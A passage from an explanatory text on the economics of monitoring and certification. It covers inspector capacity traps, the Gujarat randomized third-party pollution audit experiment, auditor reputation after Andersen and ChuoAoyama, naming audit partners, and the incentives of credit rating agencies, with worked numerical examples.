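In an invented example, the inspector is constrained with probability 0.2. A constrained inspector audits with probability 0.1 in each period, and a working inspector at maximum effort audits with probability 0.5. At the start, the firm expects an audit with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42.

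Each period without an audit multiplies the odds that the inspector is constrained by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Five such periods raise the odds from 0.25 to 4.72, and the probability to 0.83.

| Periods without an audit | Chance of a constrained inspector | Expected audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Suppose an undetected violation gains the firm 1, a detected one costs it 4, and an audit catches 90% of violations. A firm that cared only about the current period would violate once the expected audit rate fell below 0.22. A strategic firm that looks ahead is more cautious, because a finding would also cost it future profit. With a discount factor of 0.5, Lukyanov's formula implies that it will certainly violate if the expected audit rate is below 0.185. The rate is below that level after five silent periods.

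The inspector now has every reason to work hard, because there are violations to find. But hard work does not restore deterrence, because the firm already assumes that a working inspector tries as hard as possible. It doubts whether it has one. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

In 1,000 such relationships, about 143 would go five periods without an audit. The inspector would be constrained in 118 of them and working in 25. The firm would usually be right to infer that the inspector is constrained, and would be wrong in the 25 cases where a working inspector was unlucky.

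An audit that finds nothing, which Lukyanov calls a clean audit, changes beliefs about both the inspector and the firm. After five periods without an audit, one clean audit lowers the chance that the inspector is constrained from 0.83 to 0.49 and raises the expected audit rate from 0.17 to 0.31. If the firm initially had a 10% chance of being the type that always complies, that chance rises to 53%, because the audit would probably have caught a strategic firm. The periods without an audit had left the 10% unchanged because they provided no evidence about the firm.

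The theorem gives a number of consecutive missed audits after which, in every equilibrium, strategic firms violate and working inspectors try their hardest, provided the inspector does not already think the firm too likely to be the compliant type. It does not show that such a run will happen, or what the players do after a clean audit takes them outside its conditions. It also assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than even a working one who is slacking. If the firm suspects slacking, missed audits are weaker evidence that the inspector is constrained, so more of them are required. In the example, the number rises from five to 11 if a slacking inspector would audit 30% of the time.

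A more general version of the theorem covers any discount factor below 1, but the required run of missed audits can be very long when players are patient. In one of Lukyanov's examples, it is 575 in a row when the discount factor is 0.9 and 9,892 when it is 0.99. Firms might start violating much earlier, but the theorem cannot show that they do.

Lukyanov also finds that improving the worst inspectors can protect deterrence, even if the best ones lose resources. In the example, suppose constrained inspectors audit 18% of the time instead of 10%, and working ones 48% instead of 50%. The expected audit rate would still start at 42%, but after five missed audits it would be 27% instead of 17%. The resources needed for such a change depend on why the constrained inspectors audit so little.

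### Learning from other firms' tests

Firms can also learn by watching what happens to others. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a regulator is lenient, and a factory can violate in each of four years. If the regulator is lenient, the factory gains 2 a year. If the regulator is strict, the factory pays a fine of 5 for the first violation and then complies. Violating in the first year has an expected value of 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.2, so a factory on its own will try it. If it can watch a neighbor go first, it can wait a year and violate only if the neighbor is not fined, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Each factory would therefore prefer the other to go first.

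Marinovic and Szydlowski find a similar effect when one monitor oversees several managers. If the monitor can punish each offender individually and penalties are small enough, having several managers reduces manipulation, because each relies on the others to do the testing. If the monitor can punish only the group as a whole, manipulation increases, because each manager bears only part of the blame. A director who sits on several companies' boards may therefore be a better monitor than one who sits on a single board, while a supervisor who cannot tell which employee is responsible may do better with fewer employees.

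Unlike the regulator in these examples, the one in Chen, Du and colleagues' model (see the previous section) reacts to being watched, so letting firms see how it treated others can backfire. A single unpunished violation damages a regulator more when many firms can see it, so a scheme that publishes its decisions needs to be consistent from the beginning.

There is some evidence that firms respond to what happens nearby. *Punish One, Teach a Hundred* examines how Chinese companies reacted when the authorities punished state-owned firms for fraudulent loan guarantees. Other state-owned firms in the same place cut their own guarantees more than state-owned firms elsewhere did, even when all had the same information. The extra reduction must therefore come from something besides news about the regulator, perhaps the shock of seeing a neighbor suffer, so the study is not a clean test of peer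 learning.

### Comparing the models

The same silence has different effects in these models because the players see different things.

| Model | Who looks ahead | What the players see | What silence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona and Randhawa | Manager and auditor | Reported frauds | Encourages a bigger fraud, and may hide a discovery |
| Marinovic and Szydlowski | Manager and monitor | Each other's actions, and findings | Lowers trust in the monitor if there is manipulation, until the monitor gives up |
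| Cheynel and colleagues | The manager learns over time | Whether the monitor detects the fraud | Makes the fraud grow |
| Dilme and Garrett | The enforcement agency | Publicized successes | Lets deterrence fade |
| Lukyanov | Firm and inspector | Every audit, and findings | Suggests that the inspector lacks capacity |
| Chen and colleagues | The regulator | The firm's own treatment, and other firms' if published | Makes the regulator look lenient if a violation went unpunished |

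### The records a scheme must keep

Above all, a scheme must record every inspection it carries out, including those that find nothing. Suppose half of all factories always violate, and inspectors have the same capacities as in the capacity trap example. All four of these records contain no findings over five periods:

| What the record shows | Chance that the factory violates | Chance of a constrained inspector |
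|---|---|---|
| No findings, with no information about inspections | 14% | 28% |
| No inspections | 50% | 83% |
| One clean inspection | 9% | 34% |
| Five clean inspections | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

If the scheme keeps only a list of findings, a user has to treat every factory as a 14% risk. With a list of inspections, the user can see that some are a 50% risk and others almost none. The last row probably understates the risk, because the calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent 90% chance of catching a violation. If a factory has found a way to fool the inspector, five clean inspections may be hardly better evidence than one.

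The scheme should also record inspections that it planned but did not complete, and why. A series of visits canceled for lack of staff suggests a capacity problem, while a series that an inspector never tried to schedule suggests a lack of effort. More money may solve the first but not the second.

For every finding, the record should give the dates when the violation began and was discovered, and name everyone who inspected the factory in between. This shows which inspectors missed the violation and whether it grew. Recording this also gives an inspector who missed a violation a reason to hide it, as in Corona and Randhawa's model, so someone else should investigate the violation's history. The scheme can reduce this incentive by treating inspectors who belatedly report a violation they missed much more leniently than those whose miss another inspector uncovers.

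None of these records shows how good an inspector is if there were no faults to find. A certification scheme can test inspectors by planting faults. An inspector who normally catches half of all faults would miss five independent ones in a row about 3% of the time, so even a small test can identify an inspector who catches almost nothing.

Publishing the results of such tests can reduce manipulation or increase it. In the previous section's model, revealing whether each monitor was good did not reduce average manipulation and sometimes raised it, but managers there stayed only briefly and had no reason to test the monitor. In the example with long-serving managers and monitors that keep their skills up, all managers start manipulating if p is 0.6, but only the 40% with bad monitors would do so if the scheme revealed which monitors were good. If p is 0.9, nobody manipulates until the scheme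 reveals the bad monitors, and then 10% do. Marinovic and Szydlowski favor reducing uncertainty about enforcement even though it will sometimes reveal weakness. Their advice is most convincing where managers face the same monitor for years, trust in monitors is already low, and the scheme can replace monitors that fail.

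## Appointing, paying and judging auditors

The company under audit usually decides whether to replace an auditor that fails, and it may prefer a bad one. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator took this decision away from about half of the factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are unusually direct evidence on how appointment and pay affect an auditor's honesty.

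### What auditors reported when factories hired them

Since 1996, Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, samples the plant's air and water emissions, and sends its report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor that files a false report can lose its license, but before the experiment the board hardly checked the reports.

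Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but collecting and analyzing the samples for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all their samples.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat some of the readings without warning. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit clears the plant without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

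This happened even though no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. In the last section's model, a term limit reduces manipulation because the manager expects to gain nothing under the next monitor. But a plant that chooses its next auditor can pick another lenient one. Nobody compared plants with and without Gujarat's limit, so it may have done some good, but it was not enough.

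The same weakness affects rotation in financial auditing. European Union rules adopted in 2014 make listed companies change audit firms after a set period, but the company still chooses the successor. In *The auditing game*, Ehrmann and Prinz (2023) judge that these rules and later German ones have not significantly changed the game that auditors play. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen spoke in favor of mandatory rotation, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act did not include it.

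### Changing who appoints, who pays and who rechecks

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
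- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Many audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm reported violations more often where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better firms.

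Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants together, so it doesn't show this difference. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the estimated fall, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

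The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and many of them still exceeded the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%. More honest audits therefore changed conduct mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

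Every plant under the new rules received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at these plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but that year there were no plants with only the other three changes to compare them with.

The bonus is unlikely to be the full explanation. The researchers estimate that doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it, while the highest and lowest fees differed by only 17,500 rupees. An auditor that cared only about that year's income would have earned more by inventing its readings and accepting the lowest fee. Auditors probably also expected the board to drop anyone it caught inventing readings.

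The rechecks made that fear realistic. If each plant had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team that invented readings at one plant would usually avoid a recheck, but a team that did so at 15 plants, the most it could take on in a year, would avoid every recheck less than 4% of the time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

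Rechecking works only while the recheckers stay independent. The colleges never competed for these plants' business, but the researchers warn that recheckers might start to collude with auditors if the system ran for more than two years. Rechecking also works only if auditors don't know which files an inspector will open. McKenna, Pevsner and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, study a 2017 scandal in which confidential information leaked from the PCAOB to KPMG, one of the firms it inspects. They use trial transcripts to identify the audits the leak compromised.

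### Why some accurate auditors survived

Even under the old rules, a few auditors were accurate. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared 17 audit firms hired by the plants they audited. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, but the errors ranged from almost nothing to 1.5 standard deviations.

Accurate auditors still had clients, and a firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with only 17 firms this difference could be due to chance. Its clients also faced 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers attribute this to clean plants hiring accurate auditors to show the regulator that they have nothing to hide. The head of the board said that the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

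*The Market for Liars*, by McLennan and Park, models a similar two-tier market, in which auditors with a reputation for honesty refuse bribes because they fear losing it. The regulator in such a market gets good information about clean plants and poor information about dirty ones, so a plant's choice of a lenient auditor is a sign that it may be dirty. Assigning auditors at random removes that sign, but the loss is worth accepting if the reports become honest.

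### From the experiment to national rules

Gujarat's board approved a permanent reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that helped fund the study. The reform included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits a plant. 3ie's list of changes does not include the accuracy bonus, so the permanent version may achieve less than the experiment did.

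India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules. They require random assignment of auditors and bar auditors from accepting gifts or auditing their own work, but they leave the size of the fee and how auditors receive it to later guidelines. If companies can bargain over the fee, they may push it below the cost of a proper audit. Auditors' tasks under the rules also include audits that a company itself assigns, and it is unclear how these fit with random assignment.

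In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students criticize the rules because they don't require anyone to publish the audit reports and let a government official's findings override an auditor's. The students argue that the override reduces private audits to advice. The override could also be useful, since an official visit that contradicts an auditor is a kind of recheck. But it will improve auditing only if the agency that registers auditors counts these contradictions and investigates who was right.

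Auditors registered under the Indian rules may also verify projects that earn tradable environmental credits. The market for carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their own emissions, is an older example. Duflo and colleagues list it among the markets in which the party being examined chooses and pays the verifier.

Offsets are harder to police than factory emissions. A buyer who wants to claim a reduction in emissions may never learn that an offset was worthless, because it doesn't break down as a bad heater would. The amount saved is also the difference between a project's actual emissions, which a second team can remeasure, and what they would have been without the project, which nobody can observe.

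Random assignment and central payment could therefore work for offsets much as they did in Gujarat, but an accuracy bonus could reward verifiers only for what someone can remeasure. For the rest, the scheme itself could set the comparison, using one method for all similar projects, so that developers could not look for a verifier who would accept a generous comparison.

### Whether clients leave an auditor that fails

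Companies generally hire their own financial auditors, so the credibility of audits depends heavily on whether auditors lose business after a failure. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, seems an obvious test case. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after it admitted shredding documents. They concluded that investors had lost confidence in its audits.

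Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, dispute that a loss of reputation explains why the shares of Andersen's clients did worse. They attribute the difference, including for clients of its Houston office, to a sharp fall in oil prices at the same time and to Andersen's clients being in a different mix of industries from those of its large rivals. They also find little sign of a loss of reputation in two other events in the Enron affair.

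Andersen's indictment in March 2002 provides a second test. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that shares in Andersen's clients fell on the news. But the clients also faced the expense of finding a new auditor, and their shareholders could no longer count on Andersen to pay damages if its audits proved faulty. Either could have lowered share prices even if investors trusted the accounts as much as before.

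*Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) found that about 95% of the Andersen clients it studied did not switch auditors until after the firm was indicted. The indictment came only about two months after Andersen admitted the shredding, so some clients may already have been looking for a new auditor. Still, the figure gives little support to the idea that clients leave an auditor as soon as its failures become known.

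Japan provides a cleaner case because investors there rarely sued auditors, who therefore had little to lose in damages. ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PwC, failed to stop a massive accounting fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left after the authorities suspended it in 2006. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that the share prices of the firm's clients fell on news of its poor audits.

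ChuoAoyama's successor, Misuzu, also collapsed. Murase, Numata and Takeda report in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* that former ChuoAoyama clients more concerned about their own reputations tended to move away from Misuzu. Fear of lawsuits does not easily explain this pattern. The departures from ChuoAoyama itself are less clear evidence, since the suspension gave clients a practical reason to leave.

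The threat of losing a quarter of its clients may not keep an auditor honest. The certifier in the earlier example has a yearly profit of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a possible bribe of 5. If only a quarter of its clients would leave on exposure, it would lose future profits worth 2.25, so it would take the bribe even if exposure were certain.

### When a partner gains and the firm loses

An audit firm with thousands of clients has little reason to risk its reputation for one of them, but the partner in charge of that client may have more reason to. Ehrmann and Prinz point out that a single client can be a local auditor's entire business. Such an auditor may avoid looking too closely, because they could lose the client if they found something serious.

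Suppose a firm has 100 partners with five clients each. Each client brings in a yearly profit of 1, which makes it worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Partners keep half the profit from their own clients and split the other half equally among all partners. One client threatens to leave unless its partner approves false accounts. If the partner agrees, the fraud has a 10% chance of being exposed, in which case a quarter of the firm's clients will leave.

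The firm would gain 10 by keeping the client but lose 125 on average from exposure. The partner would gain 5.05 and lose only 1.25 on average, so the partner has reason to agree. Even if exposure ended the partner's career, the expected loss would be 5, still slightly less than the gain.

Exposure may not end an auditor's career, because experienced auditors are scarce. After Andersen collapsed, three of the four largest remaining firms hired most of its partners and employees, and a smaller rival, Grant Thornton, took on 60 partners and 500 other staff. Most of these people had presumably never worked on Enron's accounts, so hiring them was reasonable. But an auditor who expects to be hired elsewhere after a scandal has less reason to fear one.

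Wirecard, a German payments company whose accounts proved false, fits the theory of shallow auditing. Its auditor, EY, said that the managers had deceived it. A KPMG investigator later told a parliamentary inquiry that the firm's special audit of Wirecard had consisted essentially of standard procedures, such as getting outside parties to confirm the company's claims. In 2021, despite the scandal, EY increased its number of important audit clients.

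Ehrmann and Prinz list 84 major accounting scandals and find that auditors reported only about 11% of them. This figure understates the share of fraud that auditors catch, because a fraud that an auditor stops early seldom becomes a major scandal. Ehrmann and Prinz doubt that more transparency or higher fines would prevent collusion between auditors and managers, and put more hope in whistleblowers, journalists and short sellers.

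### Putting a partner's name on the report

Naming the partner in charge of an audit, known as the engagement partner, is an attempt to make that partner's record follow them. American audit firms have had to do this since early 2017. Some evidence suggests that investors can use the information. Basu and Shekhar cite a study of Taiwan by Aobdia and others, which found that share prices rose when a company replaced a partner who had a weak record with one who had a better record.

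Basu and Shekhar's objection concerns a new partner who takes over a client and discovers that the previous partner approved accounts against the evidence. The new partner can report this to the firm, which will dismiss the culprit, but would suffer personally for accusing a colleague.

Suppose 60% of partners are honest and the other 40% approve whatever a client wants. The evidence is misleading in one case in ten, so honest partners sometimes approve bad accounts. Of 1,000 clients in financial trouble, 460 get a favorable report that later proves wrong, 60 from honest partners and 400 from the others. The evidence was also misleading in 40 of those 400 cases, so only 360 reports went against the evidence. The firm then puts a new partner on half of the 460 audits, including 180 of the 360 in which the report went against the evidence.

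If audit reports don't name the partner, investors who see a wrong report and no dismissal cannot tell whether the old partner is still there. If new partners report every case in which the old one went against the evidence, there are 180 dismissals and 280 wrong reports with no dismissal. The current partner is honest in only 60 of those 280 cases (30 old partners and 30 new ones), so investors put the chance of honesty at 21%. When a new partner reports the old one, the dismissal that follows lets investors know that someone new is in charge, and they put the chance back at 60%. If audit reports name the partner, investors already know that the partner is new, so the chance is 60% either way and the new partner gains nothing by reporting.

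Basu and Shekhar find that naming partners in audit reports does the most harm with clients of intermediate size. A very large client can put so much pressure on a partner that the partner gives in whether or not partners are named. With a very small client, reporting a colleague improves a partner's reputation too little to be worthwhile, even when partners are not named.

Evidence from countries that introduced the naming of audit partners earlier is mixed. Basu and Shekhar cite one British study that found better audits and higher fees after partners had to sign their reports, and another that found signs of weaker checking between partners. A Dutch study found no improvement in audit quality. The rise in British fees fits Basu and Shekhar's theory, because a partner who earns more has more to lose, but it could also reflect extra work or compensation for the greater personal risk.

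The proposed remedies would give partners another reason to check each other. A regulator could penalize a partner who overlooks a colleague's misconduct, or the firm could fine the culprit and give the money to whoever reported the misconduct. The firm would have to require proof before paying, since otherwise partners could profit from false accusations.

### Questions to ask about an audit arrangement

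| Question | What the answer implies |
|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the auditor, and who picks the next one? | If the company does both, a term limit may only move it from one lenient auditor to another. |
| Does the fee cover the full cost of the work? | If not, the auditor is probably skipping some of it or making its profit from other services to the same client. |
| Does anyone repeat part of the work without warning? | If not, even a long series of good reports may say little about the company. If so, the recheckers should not depend on the auditor or its clients for business. |
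| How much of the partner's income comes from this client? | If the share is large, the firm's good name is weak protection unless someone outside the partner's team reviews the audit. |
| What happened to the partners and clients after the firm's last failure? | If the responsible partners kept their careers and most clients stayed, reputation is unlikely to prevent another failure. |
| What does an auditor gain by exposing a predecessor's mistake? | If the answer is nothing, changing partners will bring fewer old errors to light. |
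| Who acts on a bad report? | If nobody does, more honest audits will improve the information but not the company's conduct. |

A new auditor needs time to learn a complicated company's books, so a financial regulator that assigned auditors at random would probably have to keep each one in place for several years. An environmental regulator can change auditors more often, because one competent team can measure a chimney's emissions about as well as another.

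An outsider who cannot get these answers can still examine the reports. A large cluster of results just inside the limit is a reason to ask for rechecks, as it was in Gujarat. Such a cluster does not prove dishonesty, because companies that spend only what they must on compliance would produce a similar one.

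## Judging credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely an issuer is to repay a debt. The issuer usually pays for the rating, much as a company pays its auditor. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, point out that agencies assess future risks, which leaves more room for honest disagreement than an auditor's work of confirming what a company has already done.

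Rating agencies defend themselves by arguing that their reputation is their main asset. *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel, Jr* (2005) made this case to the US Senate when McDaniel was president of Moody's. He called a reputation for objective ratings "essential to our role in the marketplace" and cited a Federal Reserve study that found reputation to be a stronger influence than conflicts of interest. Moody's yearly figures also showed that its higher-rated bonds defaulted less often.

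Less than four years later, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. That morning, the major agencies still rated it investment grade, the range that many regulated investors must keep to. Jeon and Lovo (2013) report this in *Credit Rating Industry*, along with the downgrading of 36,346 structured securities that Moody's had rated.

A structured security is a claim on a pool of loans, such as mortgages, in which junior investors bear losses before senior ones do. Suppose a pool contains two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and senior investors lose money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is 1%. If both borrowers work at the same factory and would always lose their jobs and default together, it is 10%. The rating therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how closely defaults are linked, which investors cannot easily check.

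### How much other business keeps an agency honest

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) use a formal model to test the rating agencies' defense that concern for their reputation disciplines them. They find that it does so only if a large enough share of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

A simple example shows why the share matters. In each period, an issuer brings the agency one complex security, which has an even chance of being bad. The agency earns 1 if it gives a high rating and nothing otherwise, because the security won't sell without one. Good securities never default, while bad ones default 10% of the time. If a highly rated security defaults, the agency loses all its business, including its work on ordinary bonds, which brings in R per period.

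An honest agency earns 0.5 + R per period on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, its future business is worth 9(0.5 + R). A false rating gains it 1 and has a 10% chance of destroying that future, so the honesty condition is

0.1 × 9(0.5 + R) ≥ 1.

R must be at least 0.61, which is 55% of the agency's income. If fees for complex securities doubled, the temptation and the required R would double too. An agency that was honest when complex securities were a sideline may therefore become dishonest as that market grows, even if its other business doesn't shrink.

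The required share falls as bad securities default more often, from 78% if they default 5% of the time to 10% if they default 20% of the time. According to Jeon and Lovo, 78% of Moody's revenue in 2007 came from ratings, but this figure doesn't show whether Moody's had the required share, because it combines ratings of ordinary bonds with ratings of complex products.

The calculation also assumes that the agency would lose its other clients after a scandal over complex products. If the scandal put only the complex business at risk, the expected loss would be 0.45, and no amount of other income would keep the agency honest. Jeon and Lovo note that the major agencies remained very powerful after the crisis damaged their reputations. One explanation is that regulators had written ratings into their rules, so issuers needed a high rating whether or not investors believed it. Jeon and Lovo call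 this the "regulatory license" view and think both it and the reputation view are partly true.

When complex products are a major source of income, the agency in Mathis and colleagues' model is lax some of the time whatever its reputation, and it inflates ratings with certainty once its reputation is good enough. This can lead to cycles of confidence. Suppose investors have just caught an agency lying. New managers have a 20% chance of taking over each year, and 80% of new managers are honest. Even with no other evidence, investors' belief that the agency is honest climbs from zero to 39% after three years and 54% after five. If a dishonest agency inflates every rating once that belief passes 50%, the inflation resumes in the fifth year and continues until the next scandal.

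Mathis and colleagues show that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the top rating, rose over eight years. This is consistent with rating agencies becoming more lax, but honest optimism could also have produced the trend. In 2007, for example, Fitch's model assumed that house prices would keep rising, and it would have broken down if they had fallen by 2%.

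### Letting a platform choose or pay the agency

Mathis and colleagues propose that a platform pay for ratings. Macroresilience's *Ratings Reform* (2010) describes a related plan by Matthew Richardson and Lawrence White, in which the issuer still pays but the SEC picks the agency. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study such a system for structured securities. In *Regulating Credit Rating Agencies*, Schmid describes a version called the Franken Proposal, in which a central platform would assign agencies at random, but rejects it in favor of a different reform.

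Randomly assigning auditors to factories worked in Gujarat alongside prompt rechecks of the factories' emissions, but nobody can directly measure a bond's chance of default. A platform that assigned rating agencies to issuers would therefore remove the reward for pleasing an issuer without providing an equally good test of accuracy. Jeon and Lovo add that issuers could still shop around for supplementary ratings.

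Macroresilience also objects that agencies would still earn nothing from deals that strict methods prevented. An agency that judged a whole class of securities too risky would shrink the market for its own services, no matter who chose the agency. Paying agencies for each assessment, including those that lead to no sale, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because issuers would stop submitting securities they expected to fail.

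### Why accuracy falls in a boom

The value of an agency's reputation also changes with the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) find in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that an agency is more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in a boom than in a recession. Fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future all affect what an agency has to gain or lose.

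Suppose half of all periods are booms, and a careful agency earns 2 per period in a boom and 1 in a recession. A careless rating earns it an extra 1.4 in a boom or 0.7 in a recession. Investors discover the carelessness 10% of the time in a boom, when few borrowers fail, and 20% of the time in a recession. Once they discover it, they never return. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the next period is equally likely to be a boom or a recession, future business is worth 13.5. The agency's expected loss from a careless rating is then 2.7 in a recession, more than enough to keep it careful, but only 1.35 in a boom, which is slightly too little.

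If booms and recessions each have a 90% chance of continuing, the agency expects higher future earnings during a boom. Its expected loss rises to 1.48, and it stays careful. If each has only a 10% chance of continuing, the expected loss in a boom is 1.33. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro likewise find that the effect of the cycle can be weaker when economic conditions last and is stronger when they tend to reverse. They find similar results when agencies compete.

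A reader should therefore check a rating's date. A rating from the height of a boom deserves more doubt than one the same agency issued in a recession, particularly if the agency has not reviewed the boom-time rating since.

### When the issuer misleads the agency

In practice, a rating agency depends on issuers for much of its information, though the discussion so far has assumed that it knows the truth. In *Testimony of Michael Kanef*, Kanef (2007) explained to the Senate how Moody's rated mortgage securities. Its analysts examined between 40 and 60 characteristics of each loan but did not see the loan files. They relied on assurances from lenders and investment banks, and Kanef warned that misrepresented data would jeopardize the quality of a rating.

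Issuers can secretly manipulate the data behind their ratings, and more careful screening by the rating agency can lead to more manipulation. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2016) explain in *Credit Ratings* that better screening makes manipulation less likely to succeed but also raises the price of a highly rated security, so successful manipulation earns more.

Suppose 500 issuers have good projects, each worth 1 to investors, and 500 have bad projects, each of which would lose investors 1. The agency's fee is 10% of the price of a highly rated security. An issuer with a bad project can manipulate its data at a cost of 0.18; if it doesn't, the agency recognizes the project as bad. Everyone knows how well the agency screens. Their model then gives:

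| Manipulation caught | Bad issuers who manipulate | Bad issuers who get a high rating | Price of a highly rated security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 333 | 333 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 375 | 300 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 417 | 250 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 417 | 167 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 333 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the agency catches 40% of manipulation, for example, an issuer that manipulates has a 60% chance of selling for 0.33 and keeping 0.30 after the fee. That is worth 0.18 on average, which equals the cost of manipulation, so bad issuers are indifferent between manipulating and not, and only some of them do it.

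As screening improves, manipulation increases until the agency catches about half of it, and then falls. Investors benefit from better screening throughout, because fewer bad projects get high ratings, but they benefit less than they would if issuers didn't react. If the number of manipulators had stayed at 333, catching 40% of them would have left 200 bad projects with high ratings instead of 250. The issuers' reaction weakens the agency's reason to pay for moderate improvements.

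In this example, better screening always reduces manipulation if manipulating costs an issuer more than about 0.37. Cohn and colleagues also let the agency choose how much to screen. If the cost of manipulation is high, the agency screens intensively and nobody manipulates. If the cost is moderate, it screens relatively little and some bad issuers manipulate. If the cost is low, it screens moderately and every bad issuer manipulates. Punishing issuers for false data can therefore improve screening as well as deter manipulation.

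An agency that can lie about what it finds has a further reason to limit its screening. Investors would pay more for a high rating from a stricter agency, and the agency receives a share of the price, so it would be more tempted to give high ratings to projects it knew were bad. Investors foresee this, so the agency keeps its screening loose enough that it would still report honestly.

### What a wrong rating says about the agency

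Cohn and colleagues conclude that an agency's diligence is hard to infer from the accuracy of its ratings. Suppose one agency works in the market above and catches 60% of manipulation. Another catches only 20%, but works in a market where manipulation costs issuers 0.36, twice as much as in the first. In both markets, 167 of the 667 highly rated projects are bad, so the two agencies' ratings are equally accurate.

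An outsider can learn more by finding out what went wrong. If lenders falsified borrowers' incomes and the agency had no access to the files, the failure is little evidence of how hard its analysts worked. The outsider can still learn something about the agency's policy, because the agency chose to rate securities without seeing the files. If the data were accurate but the agency ignored them, it cannot blame false or missing information.

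One piece of evidence suggests that rating agencies made too little effort before the financial crisis. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, cite research by Owusu-Ansah showing that Moody's downgrades followed published house-price indices, which investors could have looked up themselves, much more closely than any private information about particular deals.

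### Who orders the rating and who pays

Investors paid for ratings by subscription until the early 1970s, when issuers began to pay instead. Jeon and Lovo attribute the change partly to fast photocopiers, which let investors read the ratings without subscribing. An issuer typically pays 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed for a rating on a new corporate bond, or $80,000 to $100,000 for a $200 million bond.

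The two main agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times. From 1971 until June 1974, Moody's charged issuers while Standard & Poor's (S&P) still charged investors. According to Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, Jiang and colleagues found that Moody's ratings were systematically higher than S&P's during those years. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings essentially matched Moody's for the next three years. This is good evidence that who pays affects how high ratings are, but it does not show whether the higher or lower ratings were more accurate.

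In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, nobody can observe how much effort a rating agency makes, and the best way to motivate the agency is to make its pay depend on whether its ratings prove right. They find that errors are larger when the issuer orders the rating than when investors do, and that both arrangements produce more errors than would be best for society.

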